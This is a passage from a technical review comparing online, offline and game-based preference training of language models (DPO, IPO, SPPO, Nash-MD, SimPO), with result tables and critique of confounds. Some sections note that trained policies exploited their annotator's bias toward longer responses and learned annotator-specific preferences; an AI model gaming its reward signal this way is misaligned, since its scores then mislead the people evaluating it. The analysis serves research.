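The curves show that the same labels improve a model more when it trains on its own responses. They don't fully separate the effect of online data from that of the game, because sampling from the current policy with the IPO loss already turns training into a game, and the pairwise proxy can produce cycles.

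### Coverage, quality and order

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better than offline training because it exposes the model to a wider range of responses. They saved every pair generated during an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, although the responses and labels were the same. Training on shuffled pairs came close to online training only on the Chatbot Arena data.

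The range of responses alone therefore can't explain the gap on the other datasets. The order matters because it matches each pair to the policy learning from it. Shuffling breaks that match, so the model may train on responses from a late checkpoint before it could have produced them, and on its own early responses long after its policy has changed.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether low-quality responses explained the weaker results of offline training. They replaced the offline responses with pairs from the much stronger final online policy, labeled by the golden model. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the one that generated the responses.

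Tang and colleagues regard this as a failure of the theory, which they read as predicting an improvement over the policy that generated the data. They suspect the cause is the theory's assumption that the dataset covers every possible response. But even with full coverage, the theory doesn't guarantee an improvement. IPO maximizes the win rate against the dataset's policy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the dataset's policy is already far from the reference, the policy that maximizes this objective may still lose to the dataset's policy.

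A further test varied where the two responses in each pair came from:

| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the starting model | Among the best |
| Starting model and online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Clearly worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Clearly worse |

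Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model or resembled its output. A large difference in quality between the two responses didn't make up for both being unlike that model's output. These results favour on-policy data over good data from other sources, and they suggest that a developer can get part of the online gain by collecting one batch of responses from the model before training.

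### Better at classifying, worse at generating

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also be used as a classifier, because its implied scores predict which of two responses the annotator prefers. Tang and colleagues asked whether policies trained offline generate worse responses because they are poor classifiers.

The proxy preference models were more accurate than the offline policies, reaching about 70% to 90% on their training data, while the offline policies peaked near 70%. But accuracy didn't predict the quality of a policy's responses. Online policies classified the pairs in the original dataset slightly worse than chance, yet they won more comparisons than offline policies that were 60% to 70% accurate. Among the offline policies, accuracy correlated little with win rate.

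The loss rewards a gap in probability between the better and worse responses, and a model can widen that gap without becoming more likely to write the better one. During offline training, the probabilities of both responses in a typical pair fell, and the loser's fell further. This makes the model better at classifying the pair, but other responses must gain the lost probability, and the stored pairs don't directly control which ones. Online training draws its pairs from responses the policy is currently likely to give, so a bad response that gains probability soon appears in the training data and can lose a comparison.

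This account suggests that fresh data partly make up for a weakness of contrastive losses such as DPO and IPO. Tang and colleagues also tested a simpler loss, Best-of-2, which trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still beat offline training on most tasks, although offline training did as well or slightly better on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, shuffled online data worked nearly as well as online training. The performance of a model that only imitates winners seems to depend more on good coverage than on seeing the data in the right order.

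Best-of-2 doesn't rule out the game as a cause either. When a policy's own samples are compared in pairs, a response's share of the winners is twice its probability under the policy times its win rate against the policy's samples. Imitating the winners is therefore a form of self-play, because it makes the policy more likely to produce responses that usually beat its own samples.

Larger policies narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy. On two of three tasks, training on shuffled online data approached the online result as the policies grew, while ordinary offline training caught up much more slowly. All these models belong to the T5 family and are small by current standards, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to newer models than its magnitude.

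### What stored responses cannot control

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why probability can move to responses outside the dataset. The explanation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it requires neither cyclic preferences nor a game.

The argument depends on how well the reference policy covers the responses that a trained policy might give. For a policy $\pi$, coverage means that some constant $C$ satisfies

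$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, whereas local coverage is enough for online reward maximization. Global coverage requires one constant to work for every possible policy, while local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

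For example, suppose that the reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C. The dataset then contains only comparisons between A and B, and each wins half of them because they are equally good. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implied scores of A and B, so a policy that gives A and B 45% each and C 10% has the same minimum loss as one that gives A and B 50% each. Yet the policy that gives C has an infinite KL divergence from the reference, since the reference never gives C.

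The KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived would rule out that policy. The penalty is an average over responses from the policy being trained, but offline DPO never samples those responses. An online method does, so it can measure the penalty and correct the drift. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$.

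A real language model gives every text some probability, so no response is quite like C. The global coverage constant is therefore finite, but it can be very large, and Song and colleagues' bound on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to it.

Song and colleagues' theory predicts that fresh responses from the current model should help even without preference labels. They tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and uses the current model's responses only to estimate the KL penalty. The summarization results in the table are averaged over three random seeds and judged by GPT-4.

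| Model and measure | Offline DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, summarization win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summarization win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 LC win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

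HyPO has no opponent and no new labels, so this gain can't come from a game or a better annotator, but it is modest. For the 1.4B model, each method's win rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a difference of 4 points is suggestive at best. On MT-Bench, the model had scored 8.10 before either kind of training, so HyPO only avoided the drop that DPO caused. HyPO's summarization win rates were also lower than those reported for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, which scores fresh responses with a reward model. Controlling drift is therefore probably only part of what online training does.

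### Why the same data can go further online

Several of the same researchers, with others, examined why online training can help even when the reward model learns only from the offline pairs (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*). In that case, the reward model's labels for fresh responses contain no new information about human preferences. The researchers prove that online and offline training end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring functions and optimization is exact. Any advantage of online training must therefore come from a failure of these assumptions.

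Swamy and colleagues' experiment comes closer than Tang's to isolating the effect of online data, because its annotator is a scalar reward model, which rules out cyclic preferences. They trained Pythia models to summarize posts, using the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters throughout. They built the reward model from the same starting checkpoint and preference pairs as the offline policy, adding a single layer to output a score.

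For the online data, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a training pair. In this report's terms, this is one round of iterative DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO over three seeds after the same number of training steps. Swamy and colleagues had tuned offline DPO heavily, and it scored well above the values in earlier papers. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human preferences.

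Besides being fresher, the best and worst of 25 samples probably differ more in quality than the two responses in an ordinary stored pair, and larger differences give cleaner labels. A developer could select pairs the same way from a large stored set, so some of the benefit attributed to online data in this comparison comes from pair selection.

In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues built a new offline dataset from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO on these pairs performed about as well as a round of online DPO from the same starting model, so resampling from that model added nothing once the stored responses matched it. A round of online DPO after the offline training still helped, because the policy had changed by then. Both of the mismatches that Guo and colleagues described therefore seem to matter, and collecting data from the starting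 model fixes only the one present at the start of training.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. They argue that a better KL penalty can't fully explain the gap, because it remained when online and offline DPO used the same regularizer. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, although more samples should have helped further if redundant samples simply made optimization easier. The reward model predicted preferences on unseen pairs more accurately than a policy used as a classifier, and the more accurate models were also better at picking good responses from many samples. These results don't explain why a reward model should learn more than a policy from the same pairs.

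Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that online training does better because judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple rule may be enough to recognize a good response, while the policy that produces such responses is much more complex. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data. Online training then searches only for policies that do well under that rule, whereas offline training has to search among all the policies that fit the preference pairs. They found support for this in an experiment where a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better.

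This explanation is harder to test than the others, and Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found the least evidence against it. If they are right, fresh samples matter mainly because they transfer information from the annotator to the policy. Self-play experiments usually use outside annotators, such as PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo, which add preference information that the offline dataset lacks. Online data should then help at least as much there as in these deliberately restricted experiments.

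### How fresh the data must be

Most self-play methods refresh their data only a few times, so it matters whether the benefit requires responses from the latest policy. Tang and colleagues varied how thoroughly they shuffled the online data. Light shuffling made the training pairs slightly out of date but left performance unchanged. Performance fell sharply only beyond a certain level of shuffling.

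Lanchantin and colleagues found that semi-online DPO, which refreshes the sampling model every few updates, matched fully online DPO. Developers can therefore generate responses in larger batches, which is easier to organize, and keep the advantage over offline training.

The result may not extend to methods that work in rounds. Lanchantin and colleagues distinguish semi-online training from iterative DPO because semi-online training can refresh the model that generates the data much more often. In SPPO, the later updates in each round train on data from an older version of the model. The same is true of iterative DPO on the same schedule, so it is a fairer baseline for SPPO than offline or fully online DPO.

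### Offline DPO, online DPO and a Nash method together

Few papers report offline DPO, online DPO and a game-based method on the same test. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their method, Diff.-NPO, adapts INPO to images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how often five automatic scorers scored the new model's images higher than the original model's. HPS, PickScore and ImageReward predict human preferences, CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the fifth rates aesthetic quality.

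The last two columns divide the total gain over offline DPO between the change to online data and the change to the Nash method.

| Scorer | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Diff.-NPO | Share from online data | Share from Nash method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 69.8% | 82.5% | 84.6% | 86% | 14% |
| PickScore | 73.3% | 77.4% | 81.6% | 49% | 51% |
| CLIP | 57.1% | 60.0% | 60.3% | 91% | 9% |
| ImageReward | 61.7% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 82% | 18% |
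| Aesthetic quality | 63.4% | 73.4% | 80.8% | 57% | 43% |
| Average | 65.1% | 74.9% | 78.5% | 73% | 27% |

On average, online data account for nearly three quarters of the gain, but this probably overstates their effect. Human users labeled the stored pairs, while the same five scorers that later evaluate the models labeled the online pairs. Switching to online data therefore also trains the model on the criteria used to evaluate it.

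The offline DPO baseline also looks weak. Imitating the preferred images in the stored dataset gave an HPS win rate of 80.7%, almost 11 points above offline DPO, and did better than offline DPO on four of the five scorers. Online DPO is only 1.8 points above that imitation result on HPS, and Diff.-NPO adds another 2.1.

Online data didn't help every method. When Hu and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own best-scoring images, the result was worse than the original model, with an HPS win rate of only 46.6%. They attribute this to the low quality of the online images, which they generated in 10 denoising steps to save time. DPO could still learn from these images because it compares a poor image with a worse one.

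The comparison between online DPO and Diff.-NPO is better controlled, because both use fresh images, the same labels and the same logistic loss. They differ in the reference policy, which is the original model in online DPO and an equal blend of the original model and the previous policy in Diff.-NPO. Hu and colleagues tried several blends, and the equal blend beat the other intermediate ones on four of the five scorers. Across two image models and three sets of prompts, Diff.-NPO's average win rate was 1.5 to 5.0 points higher than online DPO's.

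That gain is evidence that the regularizer is better, and a developer could add it to online DPO without the game formulation. The gain is unlikely to come from intransitive preferences. For each prompt, Hu and colleagues ranked eight images by their average position across the five scorers, then trained on the best and the worst. Even if a majority of the scorers preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, averaging their rankings would give each image a single number and remove the cycle.

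When Hu and colleagues replaced the logistic loss in Diff.-NPO with the squared loss that INPO derives from the game, win rates dropped substantially. On CLIP, the win rate fell from 60.3% to 54.8%, below both online and offline DPO. They point out that the squared loss assumes that winners are drawn at random according to the preference probabilities, whereas in practice the higher-ranked image always wins.

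## SPPO against iterative DPO on the same prompts and annotator

Wu and colleagues ran the closest test of a game-derived loss for language models when they compared SPPO with DPO and IPO. All three methods trained on fresh samples labeled by the same annotator, so neither online data nor better labels can explain a difference between them. The results date from spring 2024, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2025.

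### One procedure, three losses

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model from late 2023. They took about 60,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback, without its stored responses, and split them across three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote five responses to each prompt, PairRM compared them, and the best and worst became the training pair. The methods differed in their loss and hyperparameters. The group tuned the hyperparameters separately for each method, choosing those with the highest win rate on held-out prompts according to PairRM.

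Two of the losses compared are arguably derived from the game, since IPO run in rounds is INPO without INPO's fixed reference policy. If the game formulation produced the gains, IPO should show them too.

The starting model had an LC win rate of 17.11% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training changed it as follows.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% |
| IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% |
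| SPPO, win rates from five samples | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% |
| SPPO, win rates from two samples | 23.85% | 26.91% | 28.26% |

Round one gives the cleanest comparison of the losses, because every method samples from the same starting model. DPO gained 6.7 points, about 87% of SPPO's 7.7-point gain. Even the remaining point may come from SPPO's extra comparisons. When SPPO estimated win rates from only the two responses in the training pair, it scored within 0.1 points of DPO and IPO in the first round.

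SPPO leads DPO by 2.7 points after round two and 6.2 after round three. A supporter of the game formulation could argue that these rounds are the better test, because the opponent hasn't changed yet in round one. But resampling also gives DPO and IPO a new opponent each round, so updating the opponent can't by itself explain why SPPO kept improving while IPO got worse.

In the later rounds, the methods also differ in their training data, because each trains on its own model's responses. A small difference after round one therefore changes the data for round two. Part of the widening gap comes from DPO's score falling by 1.5 points between the first round and the last. If each method stopped at its best round, SPPO's lead would be 4.3 points instead of 6.2. Each round also adds 20,000 prompts, so SPPO's gain of 3.7 points after round one could come from the new prompts as well as from the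 fresher responses.

Selecting responses with PairRM improves results even without training the model. Wu and colleagues had the starting model write 16 responses to each AlpacaEval instruction and submitted the one that PairRM ranked highest. This raised the LC win rate to 22.45%, an increase nearly half as large as SPPO's total gain. Much of the gain from all three losses may therefore come from teaching the model to write directly what PairRM would have selected.

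### An independent run of the baseline

In early 2024, Snorkel AI released a model trained with iterative DPO, using almost the same recipe as the SPPO experiment. Snorkel started from the same Mistral model. In each of three rounds, it sampled five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, had PairRM rank them, and ran DPO on the top and bottom responses. The SPPO team also used Snorkel's division of the prompts into three sets, according to the model card for a later SPPO checkpoint, UCLA-AGI's *Mistral7B-PairRM-SPPO*.

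Wu and colleagues evaluated Snorkel's final model and found an LC win rate of 26.39%, which is 4.1 points above their own DPO model and 2.1 points below SPPO. The gap between the two implementations of iterative DPO is thus almost twice SPPO's lead over the better one. Snorkel's model obtains about 81% of SPPO's three-round gain, while the SPPO team's own DPO model obtains 45%.

Iterative DPO can probably do better than Snorkel's model, which Snorkel AI calls a quick demonstration. The company also reported the model's score before AlpacaEval introduced length control. On that older measure, the model won 30.22% of comparisons and SPPO won 31.02%, so more than half of SPPO's lead under length control depends on the correction. Snorkel AI warned that longer responses might have contributed to its model's ranking.

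Wu and colleagues report one training run of each method, so their results don't show how much a score would change if they trained the same model again. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which proposes another alternative to DPO, reports standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.4 points in the win rate without length control for models trained from the same Mistral checkpoint. On a benchmark of 805 instructions, the choice of instructions alone would produce errors of about that size, so these figures probably leave out differences between training runs.

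If two models' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Judging both models on the same instructions should make that standard deviation somewhat smaller. By this rough measure, SPPO's first-round lead over DPO is about half a standard deviation, and its final lead over Snorkel's model is slightly more than one. Its final lead over the SPPO team's own DPO model is more than three, which is too large to attribute to the choice of instructions. But Snorkel's result suggests that much of that lead arose because the team's DPO run fell short of what the DPO loss can achieve.

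### Two, three and five samples

The runs with different numbers of samples give another indication of noise. The two-sample and five-sample models finished within 0.3 points of each other. The later checkpoint from the SPPO team, which publishes its models as UCLA-AGI, used three samples: the winner, the loser and one other response chosen at random. The team reports an LC win rate of 30.46% for it.

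The score rises by 2.2 points from two samples to three, then falls by 1.9 from three to five. If more accurate win rates improved the model, the score should have risen both times. Unless the third checkpoint differed in some other way, ordinary variation between runs is a more likely explanation than a special benefit of three samples. The spread among these SPPO models is about as large as SPPO's published lead over Snorkel's DPO model.

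### Matches judged by PairRM

Wu and colleagues had PairRM, the training annotator, judge matches between the trained models. This tests the game formulation more directly than AlpacaEval 2.0 does.

SPPO led DPO and IPO in the first two rounds, but the IPO model beat it in the third. SPPO's final policy is therefore not a Nash policy under PairRM, and its higher AlpacaEval score did not come from getting closer to one than its competitors did. The loss to IPO doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which covers only the average policy.

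Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's success to its longer responses, since PairRM, the training annotator, doesn't control for length. That is plausible, and it makes the result harder to reconcile with the game-based explanation. IPO did best of the three methods by PairRM's standard but had the lowest LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. If so, playing the game better meant exploiting PairRM's bias toward longer responses, and SPPO may have scored well on AlpacaEval partly because it optimized less strongly for PairRM's preferences than IPO did.

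### Other benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard averages scores on six tests with fixed answers, on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, so no language model has to judge the responses. One of the six is GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

| Model | MT-Bench | Open LLM Leaderboard average | GSM8K |
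|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.51 | 65.74 | 41.93 |
| DPO by Wu and colleagues, round 3 | 7.09 | 64.52 | 32.30 |
| DPO by Snorkel AI, round 3 | 7.58 | 66.31 | 36.77 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 7.59 | 66.40 | 42.68 |

SPPO beats the team's own DPO model on all three measures, but it barely leads Snorkel's model on MT-Bench and the leaderboard average. The MT-Bench scores are also weak evidence about either method, because both models score less than 0.1 points above the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates preference-training methods poorly and that small differences on it may be random.

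On Arena-Hard, the starting model won 12.6% of comparisons, Snorkel's model 20.7% and SPPO 23.3%. SPPO's 2.6-point lead is only suggestive, because Meng and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points for similar models.

SPPO's clearest advantage over Snorkel's model is in mathematics. Snorkel's training lowered the GSM8K score by about 5 points, while SPPO's raised it slightly. The 5.9-point gap is roughly three times the standard error expected from the test's 1,319 problems. But the DPO loss doesn't always cause such a drop. When Meng and colleagues trained the same Mistral model for one round with DPO, its GSM8K score went from 40.49 to 40.33.

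### One round of DPO or SimPO with the same annotator

That one-round experiment is a second outside check on SPPO. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from the starting model and used PairRM to select the best and worst. They generated the data only once, so no model trained on responses from an updated policy.

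Their own method, SimPO, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The loss compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, and the constant $\gamma$ requires the winner to lead by a margin. SimPO has no reference policy and no opponent, and it keeps the Bradley-Terry model with the margin added.

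The table compares the LC win rates of these models and SPPO. The number in brackets is the gain over the starting model's win rate, as measured by the same team.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, measured by Wu and colleagues | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| SPPO, one round | 24.8% (+7.7) | 31.7% (+8.8) |
| SPPO, three rounds | 28.5% (+11.4) | 38.8% (+15.9) |
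| Starting model, measured by Meng and colleagues | 17.1% | 26.0% |
| IPO, one round | 20.3% (+3.2) | 35.6% (+9.6) |
| DPO, one round | 26.8% (+9.7) | 40.3% (+14.3) |
| SimPO, one round | 32.1% (+15.0) | 44.7% (+18.7) |

On Mistral, one round of DPO produced 85% of SPPO's three-round gain and scored slightly higher than Snorkel's three rounds of DPO. On Llama-3, DPO's final score was 1.5 points higher than SPPO's, but its gain was 1.6 points smaller because the two teams measured different scores for the starting model. Neither difference is large enough to rank the two methods. SimPO had a higher score and a larger gain than three-round SPPO on both models.

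The comparison matches the starting checkpoints, the source of the prompts, the number of samples, the annotator and the way of choosing pairs. Other conditions differ, and some favour the models in the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues searched over learning rates and loss settings for each method and reported the best performance, whereas the SPPO team used PairRM's judgements to select its models. For Llama-3, Meng and colleagues also searched for the best sampling temperature for evaluation, using a DPO model trained from a different starting checkpoint. SPPO spread its prompts over three rounds, so each round used only a third of them. One-round DPO should therefore be compared with the final SPPO model, provided that both teams used the full prompt set.

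Evaluation settings alone can matter as much as the choice of method. The two teams downloaded the same Llama-3 model and measured LC win rates 3 points apart. The gap is larger for Google's Gemma-2-9B-It, which Meng and colleagues list at 51.1% and the SPPO team's code repository (uclaml) lists at 45.08%. In the SPPO team's measurements, three rounds of SPPO raised Gemma's score to 53.27%. Comparing that result with Meng and colleagues' starting score would give a gain of about 2 points instead of 8.

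The one-round results also show that the loss matters a great deal even when the data are identical. With the same Mistral responses and labels, final scores ranged from 20.3% with IPO to 32.1% with SimPO. When Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's division by response length, its score fell to 19.1%, only 2 points above the starting model. On-policy data therefore don't guarantee a large gain. Dividing by length, which has nothing to do with games, raised the score by 13 points, more than SPPO gained in three rounds.

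IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, yet it did worse than DPO on both models in the SimPO paper and in the final round of the SPPO experiment. This counts against the idea that dropping the assumption is what helps.

### Is the SPPO team's explanation a game-theoretic one?

Wu and colleagues attribute SPPO's advantage to controlling each response's probability, whereas DPO and IPO control only the gap between the two responses. This explanation doesn't depend on the game, because setting separate targets for each response would have the same effect even if PairRM gave each response a single score. A developer could add a similar constraint to DPO without the game formulation.

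Some of the evidence supports the explanation. SPPO adds to IPO's loss a penalty for moving both probabilities in the same direction. Two-sample SPPO and IPO had almost equal scores after one round but were 8.2 points apart after three. A loss that lets both probabilities drift could do little damage in one round and much more over several, since each round starts from the previous round's model. The GSM8K results also fit the explanation. Meng and colleagues suggest that preference training harms performance in mathematics partly because it may fail to make the preferred responses more likely.

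Other results from the SimPO paper show that controlling each response separately is neither sufficient nor necessary for a high AlpacaEval score. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) scores winners and losers separately instead of comparing them in pairs. With PairRM's labels, it reached 24.5% on Mistral and 33.1% on Llama-3, below DPO both times. SimPO, like DPO, controls only the gap between winner and loser, and it had the highest scores. In tests on another Mistral model, increasing SimPO's margin $\gamma$ made the winning responses less likely on average, but the AlpacaEval score still rose before it fell.

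The strength of training offers a different explanation for SPPO's results in mathematics. On Llama-3, three rounds of SPPO lowered the GSM8K score by only 1 point, from 75.89 to 74.91. One round of DPO in the SimPO paper lowered it by 19 points, from 68.69 to 49.81, and SimPO did almost the same damage. Meng and colleagues then varied SimPO's learning rate on Llama-3, using a stronger annotator than PairRM and a different version of the GSM8K test:

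| SimPO learning rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0% | 78.5 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0 |
| 0.000001 | 53.7% | 57.4 |

At the lowest learning rate, SimPO produced a moderate AlpacaEval gain with almost no loss in mathematics, as SPPO did on Llama-3. The scores can't be compared directly because the annotators differed, but the pattern suggests that SPPO may preserve mathematical ability because its settings change the model less. Separating the effect of these settings from that of the loss function would require comparing SPPO and DPO at several learning rates and at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

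Later work on SPPO has also focused on the loss. *S-SPPO* (2026) keeps the self-play procedure but argues that SPPO's targets are poorly calibrated because they depend only on how far a response's estimated win rate is from one half. Its modified loss adjusts that margin according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. The annotator can give very different scores to two responses that say nearly the same thing, and a loss that uses those scores unadjusted will push the responses' probabilities apart. This problem can arise just as easily when each response has a single score as when preferences are cyclic.

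## Other Nash methods against online reward-based training

Developers of other Nash methods have also compared them with baselines that generate new responses during training, so online data alone can't explain the differences they report. The earliest experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used summarization models with under a billion parameters, and later ones used Llama-3 models with 8 billion.

### Self-play against reward maximization

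Munos and colleagues compared self-play, Nash-MD and reward-based training on summarization. All policies started from the same 770-million-parameter T5 model, already fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same 92,820 human comparisons: a pairwise preference model for the game-based methods and a scalar reward model for the reward-based baseline. The preference model was slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons, at about 78% against 76%.

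Every policy trained for 10,000 steps on its own fresh samples. The game-based methods follow the gradient

$$\nabla\log\pi(y)\left(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

where $y$ comes from the current policy, $y'$ comes from the opponent, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty towards the starting model. The baseline uses the reward model's score in place of $P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12$.

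The opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model, with weight $w$ on the starting model. At $w=0$ the policy plays against itself, at $w=1$ it always plays against the starting model, and values in between give Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues used the same $\tau$ and other settings for every $w$, so only the opponent changes from row to row in the table below.

PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model from 2023, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each win rate in the second and third columns. The 95% margin of sampling error is at most 2.3 points. The last column gives the win rate against the starting model, as judged by the training annotator, minus the KL penalty.

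| Weight $w$ on the starting model | Wins against reward-trained model | Wins against self-play model | Penalized win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | – | 98.1% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% | 98.6% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 98.3% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% | 96.7% |
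| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 21.1% | 93.3% |

Plain self-play and reward maximization tied, and each beat the starting model in at least 98% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2. The game formulation therefore gave self-play no measurable advantage, even though self-play's annotator was slightly more accurate.

Nash-MD with $w=0.125$ beat both, but the win rates don't change smoothly with $w$. Against the reward-trained model, they drop by 8 points between 0.125 and 0.25, then rise by 4. The drop is too large to be explained by sampling error, given the number of summaries judged. Variation between training runs is a likelier cause, because Munos and colleagues report one model per setting. Nash-MD's win rate against the reward-trained model averages 56% over the three weights they single out as best.

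Another experiment used an opponent whose parameters are a running average of the policy's past parameters. The final policies from two such runs won 46.8% and 32.0% of comparisons with the reward-trained model. Policies using the averaged parameters won 47.7% and 51.0%. Changing the opponent during training is therefore not enough to beat reward maximization.

Self-play's measured advantage depended heavily on the judge. Self-play beat the reward-trained model 74.1% of the time by the training annotator's KL-penalized measure, but 48.9% of the time when PaLM 2 was the judge. The KL terms may account for some of that gap. The rest suggests that the self-play model had learned preferences specific to its annotator.

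Munos and colleagues note that they did not try to optimize the hyperparameters thoroughly and that the annotators differ. They don't claim that the experiment ranks the methods.

### Why the fixed opponent did so badly

The run with $w=1$ nearly removes the game but keeps the online data, since the policy still trains on summaries it has just generated while its opponent stays fixed. The resulting model won only 21.1% of comparisons with the self-play model, which looks like strong evidence that a changing opponent helps.

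Munos and colleagues suggest that the fixed-opponent policy overfitted to its one opponent and exploited the preference model. The last column of the table doesn't support this. The fixed-opponent policy was trained to maximize the quantity in that column, yet it reached 93.3%, while the self-play policy reached 98.1% without training on it directly. An overfitted policy should do well on its own training objective, so the lower score means the optimization itself must have gone wrong.

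The gradient suggests that small differences between responses become hard to detect when the opponent is a starting model that the policy usually beats. Subtracting 1/2 from the win rate reduces noise when the opponent is the current policy, because the average win rate is then exactly one half. But against the starting model, a policy that wins more than 90% of the time receives a signal of 0.4 or more for almost every response, good or bad. Such a policy also has little left to gain. At a win rate of 98%, the remaining 2 percentage points justify at most 2.5 further units of KL divergence when $\tau=0.008$.

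Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves along with the policy, which keeps the comparisons close. This benefit doesn't depend on preference cycles, and iterative DPO has it too. A scalar reward can also separate a good response from a better one, and the reward-trained model did as well as self-play without any opponent.

### Online IPO, online DPO and Nash-MD

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the baselines a pairwise preference model as well. They used the same policy and annotator sizes as Munos and colleagues, with PaLM 2 again as the judge. The prompts were news articles from the XSum dataset.

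The experiments used online versions of IPO, DPO and SLiC. SLiC applies a hinge loss to the same margin as DPO. For each prompt, the current policy wrote two summaries, and the preference model estimated the probability that the first was better. The loss for each of the two possible labels was weighted by that label's estimated probability. The experiments also included IPO-MD, which uses the IPO loss but samples both summaries from Nash-MD's mixture. Only the reward-based reinforcement learning (RL) baseline used a scalar reward model.

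After choosing each method's settings, Calandriello and colleagues trained three models per method with different random seeds. For each pair of methods, they compared every model from one with every model from the other, on 2,000 prompts each time. The table gives the row method's average win rate against the column method.

| | IPO-MD | Online DPO | Online SLiC | Nash-MD | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
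| Online IPO | 51.5% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | – | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | – | – | 49.3% | 52.0% | 72.7% |
| Online SLiC | – | – | – | 52.1% | 72.8% |
| Nash-MD | – | – | – | – | 72.9% |

Online IPO scored 29.1 points above an even result against the RL baseline. Online DPO and online SLiC, which don't aim for a Nash policy, also beat the baseline, and they and Nash-MD scored within 0.2 points of each other. Online DPO scored 22.7 points above even, or 78% of online IPO's margin. Most of the gain over RL therefore doesn't require a Nash objective.

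The annotator may account for part of that gain. Munos and colleagues show that a fitted reward model depends on the policy that generated its training responses, because it scores each response relative to the others in its training data. A pairwise model takes both responses as input and largely avoids this dependence, so it may stay more accurate as the policy changes. That would help online DPO as much as online IPO.

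In an appendix, Calandriello and colleagues also report that the online versions of DPO and IPO clearly beat the offline ones. They add that their setup strongly favours online methods, because the starting model already writes good summaries.

### Does a mixture opponent beat plain self-play?

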